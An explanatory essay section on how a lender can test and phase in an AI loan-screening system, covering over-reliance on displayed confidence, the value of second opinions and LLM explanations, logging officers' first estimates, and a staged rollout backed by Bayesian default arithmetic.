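Many systems display a confidence level with each prediction. Cau and Spano found that people relied more on an AI when it displayed high confidence, although in the eight test cases it was right on only two of the four confident predictions and three of the four less confident ones. People may therefore follow displayed confidence even when it doesn't indicate accuracy. The results don't show that the AI's confidence was misleading in general, because Cau and Spano deliberately included many mistakes.

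A system's stated confidence also needs testing. A lender can collect the predictions that came with 90% confidence and count how many were right. Until the lender has done this, a loan officer shouldn't follow advice she would otherwise reject just because the system reports high confidence.

A second opinion helps if it brings new information and could differ from the first. Suppose the officer has two working systems with the error rates claimed earlier, and their errors are independent. If both reject her applicant with a 10% chance of default, that chance rises to about 84%. If the second system only repeats the first one's conclusion, the chance stays at 44%.

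The language model in *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) was closer to the second kind. People predicted incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with a recommendation from a conventional AI. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to explain how the facts of each case supported that recommendation. Its analysis didn't significantly improve people's decisions, whether they saw it all at once or one fact at a time.

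Li and colleagues improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance with a program that used earlier participants' reactions to choose which parts of the analysis to show. But the program needs past cases with known answers, which a lender may not have for a new system. A simpler improvement might be to ask the language model for the best case against the recommendation as well as the best case for it, although this experiment didn't test that.

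The evidence on making people record their own judgement first is mixed. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that methods that made people think harder about AI advice reduced over-reliance. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied whether specialists stated a probability before seeing the second piece of information, and found no systematic effect on the specialists' decisions. Their experiment left out the first estimate in only about a tenth of cases, so it could have missed a small effect.

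Participants in both the lie-detection experiment and He and colleagues' loan experiment also recorded an answer first, and many still switched from right answers to wrong ones. Recording a first answer is therefore not enough to prevent this, but it is still worth doing to measure reliance.

### Giving a new system more authority in stages

A lender can introduce a system in stages so that each stage provides evidence for the next. There is little direct evidence that this works better than adopting the system all at once, so the case for it depends mostly on the arithmetic.

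**Trial use without effect.** The lender runs the system on live applications without showing officers its output, then looks at people whom officers approved and the system would have rejected. Suppose the officers had put ten such borrowers at about a 10% chance of default, and the lender gives the system a 10% chance of working, slightly too little to act on. If four of the ten default, the odds that it works become

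(0.10 ÷ 0.90) × (0.4375 ÷ 0.10)⁴ × (0.5625 ÷ 0.90)⁶ ≈ 2.4

or a probability of about 71%. If only one defaults, the probability falls below 1%.

Ten loans are enough to be useful because the seller's claim is so strong. The lender would need far more to detect a modest improvement, and the calculation ignores the possibility that the system works somewhat less well than claimed. The comparison also shows how often borrowers default when the officer approves them but the system rejects them, so the lender doesn't have to assume that the officer's errors and the system's are independent. If clearly more than 1 in 7 of these borrowers default, officers should take the system's rejections seriously.

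The lender can then show officers the system's advice on small loans and set a limit on losses. At first, a rejection should prompt another check rather than an automatic refusal. If the system turns out to be useless, the lender will have wasted some staff time, but fewer good applicants will have lost a loan than if refusals had been automatic.

For each case, the lender records the officer's first estimate, the system's recommendation, the final decision and the reason for any override. The lender should use this log to judge the system, not to rank officers by how often they follow its recommendations. In Almog's experiment, freelancers rejected good advice when they knew someone would see how much they had used the AI.

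If loan officers follow every rejection the system recommends, the lender won't be able to tell from the log whether those applicants would have repaid. The lender should therefore still approve a small random sample of the rejected applicants who were near the cut-off.

Before the trial begins, the lender should write down what results would justify giving the system more authority, and for which applicants. Good results on salaried borrowers might justify letting it decide small loans to them, but not loans to the self-employed.

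People seem more cautious about letting an AI act than about asking its opinion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people were offered a choice of AI advisers for everyday moral dilemmas. They turned down all of the advisers 12% of the time when they would only be consulting one, and 38% of the time when it would act for them. Participants had no record of the advisers' results, so their caution came from how large a role the adviser would have. A lender that has such a record can be more precise, for example by withdrawing the system's authority over one group of loans when results for that group get worse. If the seller replaces the model, the new version should go back to the first stage.
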